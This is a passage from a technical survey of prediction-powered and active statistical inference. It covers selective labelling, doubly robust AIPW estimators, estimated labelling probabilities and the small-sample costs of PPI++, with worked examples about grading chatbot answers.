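Items with features x appear among the labelled items at a rate proportional to π(x). The regression must divide by π once more to correct for this, so each labelled item gets the weight (1 − π)/π². In the example with optimal probabilities, this weight is 30 for an answer about taste and 870 for an answer about facts.

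The weights matter when the relation between score and outcome is curved. Suppose three equally common ratings, 1, 2 and 3, have mean outcomes of 1, 2 and 9 and a noise variance of 1, and the analyst labels 5% of the items rated 1 or 2 and 20% of those rated 3.

| Prediction function | M × variance |
|---|---|
| Line, all labelled items weighted equally | 69.1 |
| Line, weights 1/π | 60.7 |
| Line, weights (1 − π)/π² | 51.1 |
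| Separate mean for each rating (the bound) | 27.7 |

As under uniform labelling, the excess variance from fitting a straight line is zero only if μ(X) = a + bS for every item whose label could be missing. If π depends only on the score, the same condition applies to the score-only bound, with E[Y | S] in place of μ(X). When the relation is straight, all three sets of weights give the same line in large samples. With few labels, a handful of very large weights can make the fit unstable.

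Ma and Candès also tune a single multiplier for the predictions, but the formula in their main text does not minimise this variance. With 10% of items labelled at random, the formula gives a multiplier that is one ninth of the regression slope.

### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès combined selective labelling with AIPW in a method they call active statistical inference. When a trained model is available, it works in a single batch:

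1. Compute a prediction f(x) and an uncertainty score u(x) for every item. For numerical outcomes, u comes from a second model, trained on earlier data to predict the size of the first model's error.
2. Scale u so that the labelling probabilities add up to the budget, and mix in uniform sampling. The analyst can choose τ by minimising the estimated variance on earlier data.
3. Decide independently for each item, with its own probability, whether to collect the label.
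4. Compute the AIPW estimate with the probabilities from step 2, and a confidence interval from the sample variance of the items' contributions.

A sequential version goes through the items in order and retrains the model as labels arrive. It fixes each item's prediction and labelling probability before seeing that item's label, so each item's contribution has expected value θ given everything that came before. The estimate therefore remains unbiased despite the retraining. To spread the labelling budget over the whole sequence, the method lowers the probabilities when it has collected too many labels and occasionally raises them when it has collected too few.

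The researchers tested the batch version on survey responses, census records and protein structures. They hid the known outcomes, aimed for 90% coverage and repeated each test 1,000 times. All the methods had about 90% coverage.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with labels alone | Labels saved compared with uniform labelling and the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
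| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Odds ratio for two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

For Biden's approval, the two figures imply that predictions with uniform labelling would have saved about 80% of the labels. Most of the saving therefore came from the predictions, and selection cut the remaining labels by a further quarter. Selection contributed more in the income example, where the target was a regression coefficient. The optimal probability of labelling an item is then proportional to the expected prediction error for that item multiplied by the item's influence on the coefficient. This probability varies more between items, so selection can save more.

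With a poor starting model trained on only 10 survey responses, active labelling without retraining was less precise than uniform labelling. When the model was retrained after every 100 new labels, active labelling needed about 30% fewer labels than uniform labelling for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump.

### A fixed collection or a wider population

The variances so far are for the chatbot's long-run rate. If the company wants only the share among the 10,000 answers on file, the population is finite and its outcomes are fixed numbers. The only randomness is in which labels the analyst collects, and M times the variance is

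E[ ((1 − π(X))/π(X)) (Y − f(X))² ].

With f = μ, this equals E[σ(X)²/π(X)] − E[σ(X)²]. The Var(μ) term measured how far the mix of items in the collection might differ from the mix in a wider population. It is gone because the target here is the collection itself, so that difference adds no error.

| Target | Uniform labelling | Optimal labelling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the wider population | 1.36 | 0.96 | 29% |
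| Share among the 10,000 answers on file | 1.17 | 0.77 | 34% |

The optimal probabilities are the same for both targets, because the terms that drop out don't depend on π. But the same labelling rule gives a larger percentage saving for a finite population, so savings from studies with different targets can't be compared directly.

The choice of target also affects tests of coverage. Researchers often hide the labels of a complete dataset and check whether their intervals contain its true average. An interval meant for a wider population is too wide for that test, and Ma and Candès found that such intervals contained the dataset's average more often than intended. They corrected this with a finite-population variance estimate, which weights each labelled squared residual by (1 − π)/π². The linear correction uses the same weight because both estimate the same average. To convert a finite-population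 interval into one for the wider population, the analyst adds an estimate of Var(Y)/M to the estimator's variance, which requires no further labels.

### Collecting an exact number of labels

If the analyst decides independently whether to label each item, the number of labels varies by chance. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, replace these independent decisions with conditional Poisson sampling, an established method in survey statistics. In principle, the analyst makes a random decision for every item and repeats the whole draw until it contains exactly n items. A faster algorithm samples from the same distribution. Another algorithm adjusts the initial probabilities so that each item's final chance of selection is π(x).

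They prove that fixing the number lowers M times the variance by

(E[(1 − π(X))(Y − f(X))])² / E[π(X)(1 − π(X))].

With a constant π, the gain from fixing the number of labels is ((1 − π)/π)(E[Y − f(X)])², the variance added by a constant error in f. The gain is zero if f = μ. In large samples, fixing the number of labels has the same effect as adding a multiple of π(X) to the prediction function and choosing the multiplier by weighted least squares. An analyst who includes π among the regressors can therefore get the same precision when deciding independently whether to label each item, although the number of labels will still vary.

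Skalnes and Oberst compared designs over 5,000 repetitions at budgets from 100 to 1,000 labels. In two tests, they distorted the model's predictions of approval. In four others, they applied an income model trained in California to other states. The table shows the change in typical error when the fixed-size design replaces each alternative, and includes only the two states where the income predictions were most biased.

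| Data | Bias of the predictions | Against independent decisions | Against a simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden approval, original model | −1% | no significant change | −9% |
| Biden approval, distorted model | +35% | −16% | −11% |
| Trump approval, distorted model | +115% | −13% | +86% |
| Income in Alabama | +29% | −3% | −15% |
| Income in Oregon | +23% | −4% | −15% |

The fixed-size design was never significantly worse than independent decisions, but it couldn't make up for a bad uncertainty score. The distorted model for Trump predicted 65% approval when the true figure was 30%, and using its scores meant labeling the wrong people. In such cases, Skalnes and Oberst recommend a simple random sample or a different model for choosing the probabilities.

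### Choosing the next item from the whole pool

Sequential active inference decides once whether to label each item and can't return to one it has skipped. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new item from all those still unlabelled. In each round, the method estimates the population mean by combining the known labels with current predictions for the remaining items. It then draws one item, divides that item's residual by M times its selection probability in that round, and adds the result to the estimate as a correction. The final estimate is the average of the corrected estimates from all rounds. It is unbiased for the mean of the finite population, and every draw produces a new label.

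They compare this with batch active inference in an idealised setting where both methods can use the size of every residual. If the analyst labels a small share of the items, the ratio of variances is approximately 1/(1 − b²), where b is the sum of the residuals divided by the sum of their absolute values. The value of b² is 1 if all residuals have the same sign and 0 if they cancel. Under these conditions, the fixed-size formula gives the same ratio, so the advantage comes from fixing the number of labels.

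In practice, the model also learns during sampling. Wu and colleagues tested yes-or-no outcomes in eight datasets, with labeling budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the items. They excluded one dataset from the efficiency comparison because its intervals were unreliable. Their method was more precise than sequential active inference at all ten budgets in five of the remaining datasets, at nine in the protein dataset and at three in a dataset of potential HIV drugs.

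Pro-active inference compared less favourably with simpler methods. It was more precise than uniform labelling with predictions in only four of the seven datasets, and less precise than uniform labelling without predictions in two. Uniform labelling without predictions is plain IPW, which is a weak baseline because its variance is twice that of the labelled mean for a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of 50%.

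Retraining explains much of this pattern. The researchers retrained the model after every label, and the first update made its predictions worse on average in three datasets, the same three in which uniform labelling with predictions did better. Keeping the original model throughout reversed the result in all three but also removed the method's advantage in the datasets where retraining had helped.

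The excluded dataset contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so selective labelling rarely chose them. When a sample misses these cases, the estimated fraud rate and its estimated uncertainty are both too low. With a budget of 2.5%, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 64.6% of the time under pro-active inference and 82.0% under sequential active inference, compared with 92.1% under uniform labelling.

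### Learning the labelling curve

OPAL, the method of Ma and Candès, fits a smooth curve that gives the labelling probability for each uncertainty score. It chooses the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best solution. The smoothness limits the damage from individual bad scores, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a mixing proportion. The result still depends on the variance estimates used to fit the curve.

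OPAL can also optimise directly for targets other than a mean. One application used 19,596 chest X-rays and a pre-trained model to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40. With labels for 10% to 20% of the patients, OPAL nearly tripled the effective number of labels and was more precise than labelling in proportion to uncertainty. In a smaller breast-cancer dataset, with 746 patients in the analysis and a weak classifier, proportional labelling was about as precise as using the same number of labels without predictions, and OPAL was more precise than both.

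Part of this gain is specific to comparisons between unequal groups. Only a fifth of the X-ray patients were under 40, and the competing methods divided their labels in proportion to group size. OPAL could direct more labels to the smaller group, whose estimate limits the precision of the odds ratio. In the protein data, where the groups were more balanced, its advantage over proportional labelling was smaller. The gain for a single mean is likely to be smaller than the X-ray result suggests.

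### An application to grant records

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used selective labelling to estimate how much US charities and foundations gave to universities for research. Tax returns describe the purpose of each grant in a few words, and many grants share the same text. The data contain 121,070 distinct texts. Three language models and a rule-based classifier labelled all of them, and people read a sample of 651. Since the target is a sum of money, the best probability of labelling a text is proportional to the total dollars of the grants that use it multiplied by the expected error of its prediction.

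Koomullil simulated different labelling policies on the texts that people had already read. One policy used its first labels to calibrate the predictions and then chose the rest selectively. With 100 labels in total, including those first ones, its typical error was 42% lower than when the chance of selection depended on dollars alone, an improvement that would otherwise take roughly three times as many labels. The gain almost disappeared when the calibration model was fitted with the strongest penalty tried. With an uncalibrated predictor, the theoretical rule did worse than selection by dollars, and without a minimum labelling probability its intervals contained the true total too rarely.

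The application also shows that predictions can reduce the variance much less when the choice of which items to label already uses the same information. In a simulation with 651 labels, adding calibrated predictions to a simple random sample of texts reduced the variance by a factor of 7.0. When the sample was stratified by the language models' votes and weighted by dollars, adding the same predictions reduced it by a factor of only 1.1.

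Disagreement between readers caused more uncertainty than sampling did. Koomullil's estimate for research ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion depending on which of three readers supplied the labels, while the 95% interval based on their agreed labels was $1.4 billion wide.

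## Labelling probabilities that must be estimated

An analyst who designs the labelling knows π(x) exactly, but labels often come from a process that nobody designed. A hospital has test results only for patients whom doctors decided to test, and a company may have verdicts only on the chatbot answers that users chose to report. Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021) note in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* that sicker patients may be more likely to have labels in electronic health records. If the recorded features capture everything about sickness that influenced the testing, labels are still missing at random, but the analyst has to estimate π(x) from the data.

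### Evaluating a classifier with unequal labels

Zou and colleagues apply their generalised version of PPI to the evaluation of classifiers. Suppose a test calls an item positive when some measurement exceeds a cutoff. Two of the targets are its true positive rate, which is another name for sensitivity, and its false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. A third target, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random positive item has a higher measurement than a random negative one. All three depend on labels, and the estimator for each has three steps:

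1. Compute the quantity from the labelled items, giving each the weight 1/π(X).
2. Repeat the calculation with the model's prediction in place of the label, once on the weighted labelled items and once on all items without weights.
3. Multiply the difference between the two prediction-based results by a fitted coefficient, and add it to the result of step 1.

The coefficient minimises the variance, so in large samples the predictions never make the estimate less precise than step 1 alone.

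The researchers tested this on 1,599 red and 4,898 white Portuguese wines to see how well a wine's density identifies it as red. They trained a logistic regression on 2,000 of the wines. They revealed the colour of each remaining wine with probability 0.3 if it was rated above 6 for quality, and 0.2 otherwise. The table gives estimates with standard errors in brackets.

| Target | Weighted labels alone | With predictions | All labels revealed |
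|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.214 (0.026) | 0.204 (0.012) | 0.202 (0.012) |
| False positive rate | 0.097 (0.011) | 0.110 (0.005) | 0.111 (0.005) |
| AUC | 0.790 (0.015) | 0.772 (0.008) | 0.775 (0.007) |

Using the predictions roughly halved the standard errors, as would collecting about four times as many labels. Colour was unusually easy to predict, with a model AUC of 0.996.

The calculation used the true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Zou and colleagues give a theorem for unknown probabilities, but no experiment. If the analyst estimates π(x) with a correct parametric model, such as a logistic regression with the right terms, the estimator still converges to the true value. In large samples, it is also at least as precise as an estimator that uses only the labels, weighted with the same estimated probabilities.

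### Why the bound stays the same

For a population mean, not knowing π(x) doesn't raise the efficiency bound. The likelihood of one item's data is a product of three factors:

p(X) × π(X)^R (1 − π(X))^(1−R) × p(Y | X)^R.

The log-likelihood is a sum of three separate terms, which describe the mix of items, the labelling and the outcomes. The mean, θ = E[μ(X)], depends only on the first and third. Because the terms are separate, learning the true π changes the labelling term but provides no information about the other two.

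In the earlier example with everyday and mathematics questions, the two labelling probabilities are now also unknown. Learning that both are exactly 10% would not help the analyst estimate the share of everyday questions or the two acceptance rates.

Hahn (1998), in *On the Role of the Propensity Score in Efficient Semiparametric Estimation*, proved the result for the average effect of a treatment. That problem has the same structure, because each patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive is missing.

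Knowing π does give the analyst more estimators to choose from. AIPW is then unbiased for any f. If π is unknown, a regular estimator must also stay on target when π changes slightly, which requires its influence function to be uncorrelated with (R − π(X))h(X) for every function h. For AIPW with prediction function f, that covariance is

E[(1 − π(X)) (μ(X) − f(X)) h(X)].

It is zero for every h only if f equals μ wherever labels can be missing. This leaves only the efficient influence function, so none of the additional estimators available when π is known is more efficient.

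The result doesn't extend to every target. Hahn found that knowing the probabilities does matter for estimating the average effect among people who received the treatment. Similarly, a social-media company might want the share of problematic comments among those that moderators checked, rather than among all comments. That share depends on π, because π is how likely moderators are to check each comment. In the example with two kinds of question, if π is unknown, the best estimate of the corresponding average is the plain labelled mean, which has a variance of 2.40. If the analyst knows that π is the same for both kinds, that average equals the population mean, and the bound falls to 1.59.

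### Why estimated weights can beat known ones

Plain IPW becomes more precise when estimated probabilities replace the true ones. In the example with 500 answers of each kind, suppose people happen to grade 58 everyday answers and accept 52 of them, and grade 42 mathematics answers and accept 13 of them. With the true probability of 10%, every label has a weight of 10, and the estimate is 65 × 10/1,000 = 65%.

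The observed labelled fractions are 58/500 and 42/500, so the estimated weights are 8.6 and 11.9. The estimate becomes

(52 × 8.6 + 13 × 11.9)/1,000 = 60.3%,

close to the true 60%. The true weights are right on average over repeated samples, but the estimated ones correct for the surplus of everyday labels in this sample. The calculation is the same as averaging the grades within each group and weighting the two averages equally.

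Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved that IPW with flexibly estimated probabilities reaches the efficiency bound. In an addendum, Hirano and colleagues give the influence function:

RY/π(X) − θ − (μ(X)/π(X)) (R − π(X)).

The first two terms are the influence function of IPW with known π, and the last comes from estimating π. Collecting terms gives μ(X) − θ + (R/π(X))(Y − μ(X)), the efficient influence function. Estimating the probabilities therefore lowers the variance by E[((1 − π)/π) μ(X)²]. In the example, the reduction is 9 × (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 4.05, from 5.64 to the bound of 1.59.

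A cruder estimate of π achieves only part of the gain. Using one labelled fraction for all answers gives the labelled mean, with variance 2.40, even though a single fraction is the correct model for π here. Hahn similarly found that adjusting only for the propensity score can lose efficiency in experimental data. A feature that predicts the outcome is worth including in the model for π even if it does not affect labelling.

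### The bias is a product of two errors

With real features, the estimate π̂(x) may be wrong by more than chance. For fixed functions π̂ and f, the AIPW contribution of an item with features X has expected value f(X) + (π(X)/π̂(X))(μ(X) − f(X)). Subtracting μ(X) and averaging gives the bias:

E[ ((π(X) − π̂(X))/π̂(X)) × (μ(X) − f(X)) ].

The first factor is the relative error in the labelling probability and the second is the error in the prediction function. If either is zero for every item, the bias is zero.

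Suppose users' choices lead to labels for 16% of everyday answers and 4% of mathematics answers. The mean of the labelled answers is then 78%, although people would accept only 60% of all answers. The table shows the bias of AIPW in percentage points.

| Prediction for everyday / mathematics | π̂ = 10% / 10% | π̂ = 13% / 7% | π̂ = 16% / 4% (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 18.0 | 9.9 | 0 |
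| 0.8 / 0.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Improving both functions partway reduces the bias from 18.0 to 3.3 points, more than either improvement achieves alone.

An estimator is doubly robust if it converges on the true value when either the labelling model or the outcome model is correct. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) gives an easy way to compute one. The analyst adds 1/π̂(X) as an extra regressor in the outcome regression, fits the regression to the labelled items by least squares, and averages the fitted values over all items. Least squares makes the residuals weighted by 1/π̂(X) sum to zero, so the AIPW correction is zero and the average is already the AIPW estimate.

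They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people, with a true mean of 1:

| Estimator | Incorrect model | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | Labelling | −0.31 | 0.12 |
| Outcome regression | Outcome | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Labelling | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Outcome | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | Both | −0.32 | 0.12 |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimator was about as biased as the simpler ones. Bang and Robins suggest comparing all three estimates, since a large gap between the doubly robust estimate and either simpler estimate is evidence that the simpler estimator's model is wrong. The check can miss errors, because two estimates based on wrong models can agree.

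### How fast both estimates must improve

Double robustness guarantees convergence to the true mean, but to reach the efficiency bound, the bias must also shrink faster than the standard error, which is proportional to 1/√M. If π̂ stays above some fixed positive number, the bias is at most a constant times the product of the root-mean-square errors of π̂ and f. Both errors must therefore go to zero, and their product must shrink faster than 1/√M. Zou and colleagues give this condition for a prediction model trained on outside data.

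The condition holds if each error shrinks faster than M^(−1/4), which is much slower than the 1/√M rate of a correct parametric model. Flexible machine-learning methods can sometimes converge faster than M^(−1/4). The condition can also hold when f improves slowly, if π̂ improves quickly enough to compensate.

If f converges to the wrong function, the product of the errors shrinks only as fast as the error in π̂. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap*, point out that a normal limiting distribution then typically requires a correct parametric model for π with few coefficients. The estimate's variance also usually exceeds the bound. IPW with group fractions is an exception. Its f is zero, and the product of the errors shrinks at the rate 1/√M, the same rate as the standard error. The product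 therefore still affects the variance, lowering it from 5.64 to 1.59.

### What a linear correction no longer guarantees

PPI and PPI++ use the overall labelled fraction as π for every item. Song and colleagues note that the original PPI is not doubly robust, so it can be biased when labelling depends on the features.

The judge in the earlier example guesses the kind of question from the text and is right 80% of the time. When 16% of everyday answers and 4% of mathematics answers are labelled, 86% of the labelled answers that the judge classifies as everyday are acceptable, compared with 78% of all the answers it classifies that way. For those it classifies as mathematics, the figures are 60% and 42%. A linear correction fits the labelled figures perfectly and gives an overall estimate of 73%. It removes only 5 of the labelled mean's 18 points of bias, and collecting more labels in the same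 way doesn't remove the rest.

The same problem arises when labelling depends only on the score, if the relationship between the outcome and the score is curved. In the earlier example, three ratings have mean outcomes of 1, 2 and 9, and 5%, 5% and 20% of their items are labelled. An analyst who treats the labels as a random sample and fits a straight line estimates the mean as 4.29, when it is actually 4. Fitting a separate mean for each rating would give 4, because f would then be correct and the wrong π would not bias the estimate.

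When labelling is not random, the quality of the prediction function affects bias as well as precision. An analyst with a fixed, imperfect score therefore needs a good model for π and needs to keep the features that influenced labelling, even if the score seemed to make them unnecessary.

### When some probabilities are very small

The unexplained part of the efficiency bound, E[Var(Y | X)/π(X)], grows without limit as the labelling probability π(X) approaches zero. For example, it grows if everyday answers keep a labelling probability of 10% while the probability for mathematics answers falls.

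| Labelling probability, mathematics | Bound | Items needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 11.0 | 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 105.5 | 66,400 |

With a continuous feature, the bound can be infinite even if every item has some chance of a label. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and π(x) = x, the average of 1/π(x) is infinite. If π(x) = √x, the average is 2. The bound therefore depends on how quickly the probability falls and how many items lie where it is low. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Khan and Tamer that assuming probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 does not guarantee a finite bound for a treatment effect. A common response is to drop the items with very low probabilities, but this changes the target to the average over the remaining items.

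A different problem arises when unlabelled data accumulate much faster than labels, so that π(x) falls towards zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues for the mean, and Testa and colleagues for a wide class of targets, show that AIPW still works. Its precision then depends on an effective sample size:

M / E[1/π(X)].

Under random labelling, this equals n, the number of labels. With 1,000 answers, half labelled with probability 16% and half with probability 4%, it is 64, although the expected number of labels is 100. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of this number, provided the number keeps growing. Testa and colleagues prove that AIPW still has the smallest possible limiting variance on this scale when the estimates of both functions converge to the true functions. The earlier result by Xu and colleagues, for a labelled share that shrinks to zero, assumed random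 labelling.

The requirements on π̂ and f become harder to meet, because the bias must now be small relative to the effective sample size instead of M. Since the bias depends on the relative error in π̂, mistaking a labelling probability of 0.1% for 0.2% causes as much bias as mistaking 10% for 20%. Zhang and colleagues propose a logistic model in which the overall labelling rate falls as the dataset grows, while each feature keeps the same effect on the odds. The precision of its coefficients depends on the number of labels, so adding unlabelled items barely improves it.

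Testa and colleagues used AIPW to estimate the average weight gain of 1,561 smokers over about ten years, treating the outcomes of everyone who drank alcohol as missing. The 195 abstainers had gained 1.88 kg on average, and AIPW estimated 2.34 kg for all the smokers. When the researchers kept only the outcomes of the 89 very active participants, AIPW gave 2.91 kg, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 5.24. They interpret the gap between the AIPW estimate and the labelled mean as a corrected bias. Comparing the estimate with the actual average for all the smokers would have been a better check, and the records included the hidden outcomes needed to compute it.

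### Labelling that depends on the unseen outcome

The smoking application also assumes that drinkers and abstainers with the same recorded features gained the same weight on average. Testa and colleagues suggest that the wide variation in estimated labelling probabilities supports the missing-at-random assumption. Such variation shows that labels are not missing completely at random, but labelling could still depend on the outcome among people with the same features.

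No analysis of the observed data can show whether labelling depends on the outcome after accounting for the features. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and users report 10% of the bad answers and 2% of the good ones, regardless of the answers' other features. People check and label every reported answer. Of 10,000 answers, users report 400 bad ones and 120 good ones, so 77% of the labelled answers are bad. A chatbot with 77% bad answers, whose users report a random 5.2% of them all, would produce the same data. An analyst could fit both the labelling rate and the labelled outcomes perfectly, and AIPW would still give 77% rather than the true 40%.

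Predictions help only to the extent that they account for the link between outcome and labelling. When Song and colleagues made expensive homes in their housing-price data 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as cheaper ones to have labels, the bias generally grew as this selection became stronger.

The company needs to choose for itself which answers to label. If people grade a random 200 of the 9,480 unreported answers, the analyst can treat a user's report as a recorded feature. The labelling probability is then 1 for reported answers and 200/9,480 for the others, so labels are missing at random by design. The estimate equals the true 40% on average, with a standard error of about 3.3 points even without a judge.

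## Few labels, and predictors trained on those labels

The efficiency bound describes large samples, but predictions are most attractive when labels are few. With 20 labels, the covariance between score and outcome can only be estimated roughly, and the resulting error in the fitted coefficient adds to the error in the mean. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this added error by deriving the exact variance of cross-fitted PPI++ with an unlimited pool of unlabelled items. For normally distributed data, it also derives the exact variance without cross-fitting.

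### The price of fitting the coefficient

With an unlimited pool, the analyst knows the mean and variance of the score, and PPI++ becomes

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ̂ (E[S] − S̄_n).

The best coefficient is λ* = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S). The fitted λ̂ uses the covariance among the n labelled items instead of the true one. If λ̂ is right on average and independent of the two sample averages, expanding the square gives

Var(θ̂) = (Var(Y)/n)(1 − r²) + (Var(S)/n) E[(λ̂ − λ*)²].

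The first term is the large-sample variance, and the second is the variance added by estimating λ*. With λ* known, predictions would reduce the variance by r²Var(Y)/n, which equals λ*²Var(S)/n. PPI++ therefore has lower variance than the labelled mean only if the typical error in the estimated coefficient is smaller than the coefficient itself.

For normal data, sample averages are independent of the sample covariance, so the formula holds even when the same labels supply both. The covariance from n pairs has variance Var(Y)Var(S)(1 + r²)/(n − 1). Relative to the labelled mean, the variance of PPI++ is then

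1 − r² + (1 + r²)/(n − 1).

This is below 1 when r²(n − 2) > 1, which means

|r| > 1/√(n − 2).

Two-fold cross-fitting estimates the coefficient for each half of the labels from the other half. Each coefficient therefore depends on only n/2 labels, and the condition becomes |r| > 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Labels | Correlation needed, same labels for both steps | Correlation needed, two-fold cross-fitting |
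|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A limited pool hardly changes the thresholds. With 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled items, the formula Mani and colleagues give for this case raises the threshold from 0.236 to 0.241.

The extra variance remains even when the correlation is above the threshold. The next table gives variances for 20 labels and normally distributed data, relative to the variance of the labelled mean.

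| Correlation | Large-sample formula | PPI++, same labels | PPI++, two-fold cross-fitting | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the least-squares version of the linear correction, which estimates the variance of the score from the labelled items only. For normal data its relative variance is (1 − r²)(n − 2)/(n − 3), which gives the same threshold of 1/√(n − 2). But with a good score, the relative variance is much closer to the large-sample value. If the 20 labelled items have widely spread scores, the estimates of both the covariance of score and label and the variance of the score are too large, and the errors largely cancel in the ratio.

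### Yes-or-no outcomes

For yes-or-no verdicts and labels, the threshold also depends on how common a yes is. If the yes rate is 50% for both, cross-fitted PPI++ beats the labelled mean when |r| > √(m/(m² − 2)), where m = n/2 is the number of labels in each half. This is close to the threshold for normally distributed data. When yes is rare, the exact variance formula gives much higher thresholds.

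| Rate of yes, for both verdicts and outcomes | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 10% | never better | 0.49 |

With 20 labels and a 10% rate of yes, the estimate with a fitted coefficient has 1.44 times the variance of the labelled mean, even if the judge is perfect. The best coefficient is 1, but each half contains only ten labels. If none of the ten is a yes, which happens 35% of the time, the fitted coefficient is 0. It is 1.1 if one is a yes and 2.0 if two are. Plain PPI, which fixes the coefficient at 1, would have no error here. A least-squares slope would also be exactly 1 in any half with at least one yes.

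Mani and colleagues also give a simpler condition for yes-or-no data, under which unequal rates lower the threshold. For a positively correlated judge, this is correct only if the rate of yes verdicts and the rate of yes outcomes are on opposite sides of 50%. A useful judge usually has both rates on the same side, and the full condition in the paper's footnote then gives a higher threshold.

The experiments tested the theory on two datasets from the original PPI work, one on protein structures and one on galaxies. Each setting used 50,000 draws of fewer than 50 labelled items, with the remaining items treated as unlabelled. The experiments also replaced the original predictions with noisier ones.

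| Dataset, original predictions | Labels needed to beat the labelled mean, same labels | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 10 | 20 |
| Galaxies | 6 | 12 |

Some of the noisier predictions made PPI++ worse at every sample size tested, although the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew. The protein results also show that the rule for normal data can underestimate how many labels are needed. For one of the degraded protein models, whose correlation with the outcome was 0.48, the rule gives 7 labels, or 13 with cross-fitting. The original model had a higher correlation and still needed 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting.

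### Why reusing the labels causes bias and narrow intervals

PPI++ is unbiased if the coefficient is fixed in advance or comes from other labels. If the same labels supply both λ̂ and the averages, the two are usually dependent, and the estimate has a bias of

−Cov(Y, (S − E[S])²) / (n Var(S)).

Chaganty and colleagues showed in 2018 that the bias of a similar estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Mani and colleagues later derived this exact expression. For a yes-or-no judge with acceptance or flagging rate p and regression slope b, the bias equals −(1 − 2p)b/n.

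In the earlier example of factual errors, the judge flags 24% of answers and the slope is 0.614. The estimated error rate is too low by an average of 1.6 percentage points with 20 labels and 0.6 points with 50. The fitted coefficient tends to be large when the sample contains too many flagged answers and small when it contains too few, so downward corrections are strong and upward corrections are weak. A sample with no flagged answers gets no correction.

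This bias is small compared with a standard error of about 7 points for 20 labels. The intervals are a bigger problem. The usual variance formula treats λ̂ as a number fixed in advance, and with an unlimited pool it reduces to

(1/n) [sample variance of Y − (sample covariance)²/Var(S)].

The subtracted term is a square, so the reported variance never exceeds that of the labelled mean, even if the score is pure noise. The analyst chooses the coefficient that minimizes the estimated variance in this sample, then reports that minimum. For normal data and 20 labels, the ratio of the reported variance to the labelled mean's variance averages 0.95 when the correlation is zero, but the true ratio is 1.05. When the correlation is 0.9, the reported ratio averages 0.09 and the true ratio is 0.29, so the interval is only a little more than half as wide as it should be.

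In the protein experiments of Mani and colleagues, intervals contained the true mean substantially less often when the same labels were used to set the coefficient and estimate the variance than with cross-fitting. Cross-fitted intervals were wider and had about the same coverage as those from the labels alone. Cross-fitting avoids the problem because the labels used to estimate the variance don't influence the coefficient applied to them. However, it usually gave a less precise estimate, so the analyst gives up some accuracy for better coverage. Using five or ten folds instead of two reduces this loss, since each coefficient then comes from most of the labels.

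### Whether tuning always improves on the labels

The PPI++ paper claims that its confidence sets "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This is true of the asymptotic variance unless the scores are uncorrelated with the labels, in which case PPI++ and the labelled mean have the same asymptotic variance. For normal data and a fixed nonzero correlation r, PPI++ is more precise than the labelled mean once the number of labels n exceeds 2 + 1/r². This requires more than 6 labels for a correlation of 0.5 and more than 102 for a correlation of 0.1.

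PPI++ can be worse than using the labels alone at any fixed number of labels n, because some scores will always have a correlation below the threshold. For normal data, the loss is at most a fraction 1/(n − 1) of the variance, or about 5% with 20 labels. Scores that cause a loss also could not have helped much, since a correlation of 0.24 could reduce the variance by only about 6% even with the best coefficient. The more serious risks are rare outcomes, where the loss can be much larger, and intervals that look more precise than they are.

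An analyst can't reliably tell from the sample whether the correlation exceeds the threshold, because with 20 labels the sample correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, about as large as the threshold itself. Mani and colleagues instead recommend using prior knowledge of the score's quality, which could come from an earlier evaluation on similar items.

### A predictor that has memorised its labels

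So far the score has come from a model trained elsewhere. An analyst without such a model may train one on the labelled items. This requires estimating an entire function from few labels, so reusing those labels to estimate the mean can do far more damage.

Suppose a company has 100 chatbot answers, and people grade four of them as 1, 0, 0 and 1. The true share of acceptable answers is 50%, and the recorded features are unrelated to quality. The company trains a nearest-neighbour predictor, which gives each answer the grade of the most similar graded answer. Each graded answer is its own nearest neighbour, so the predictor is right on all four and the correction term is zero.

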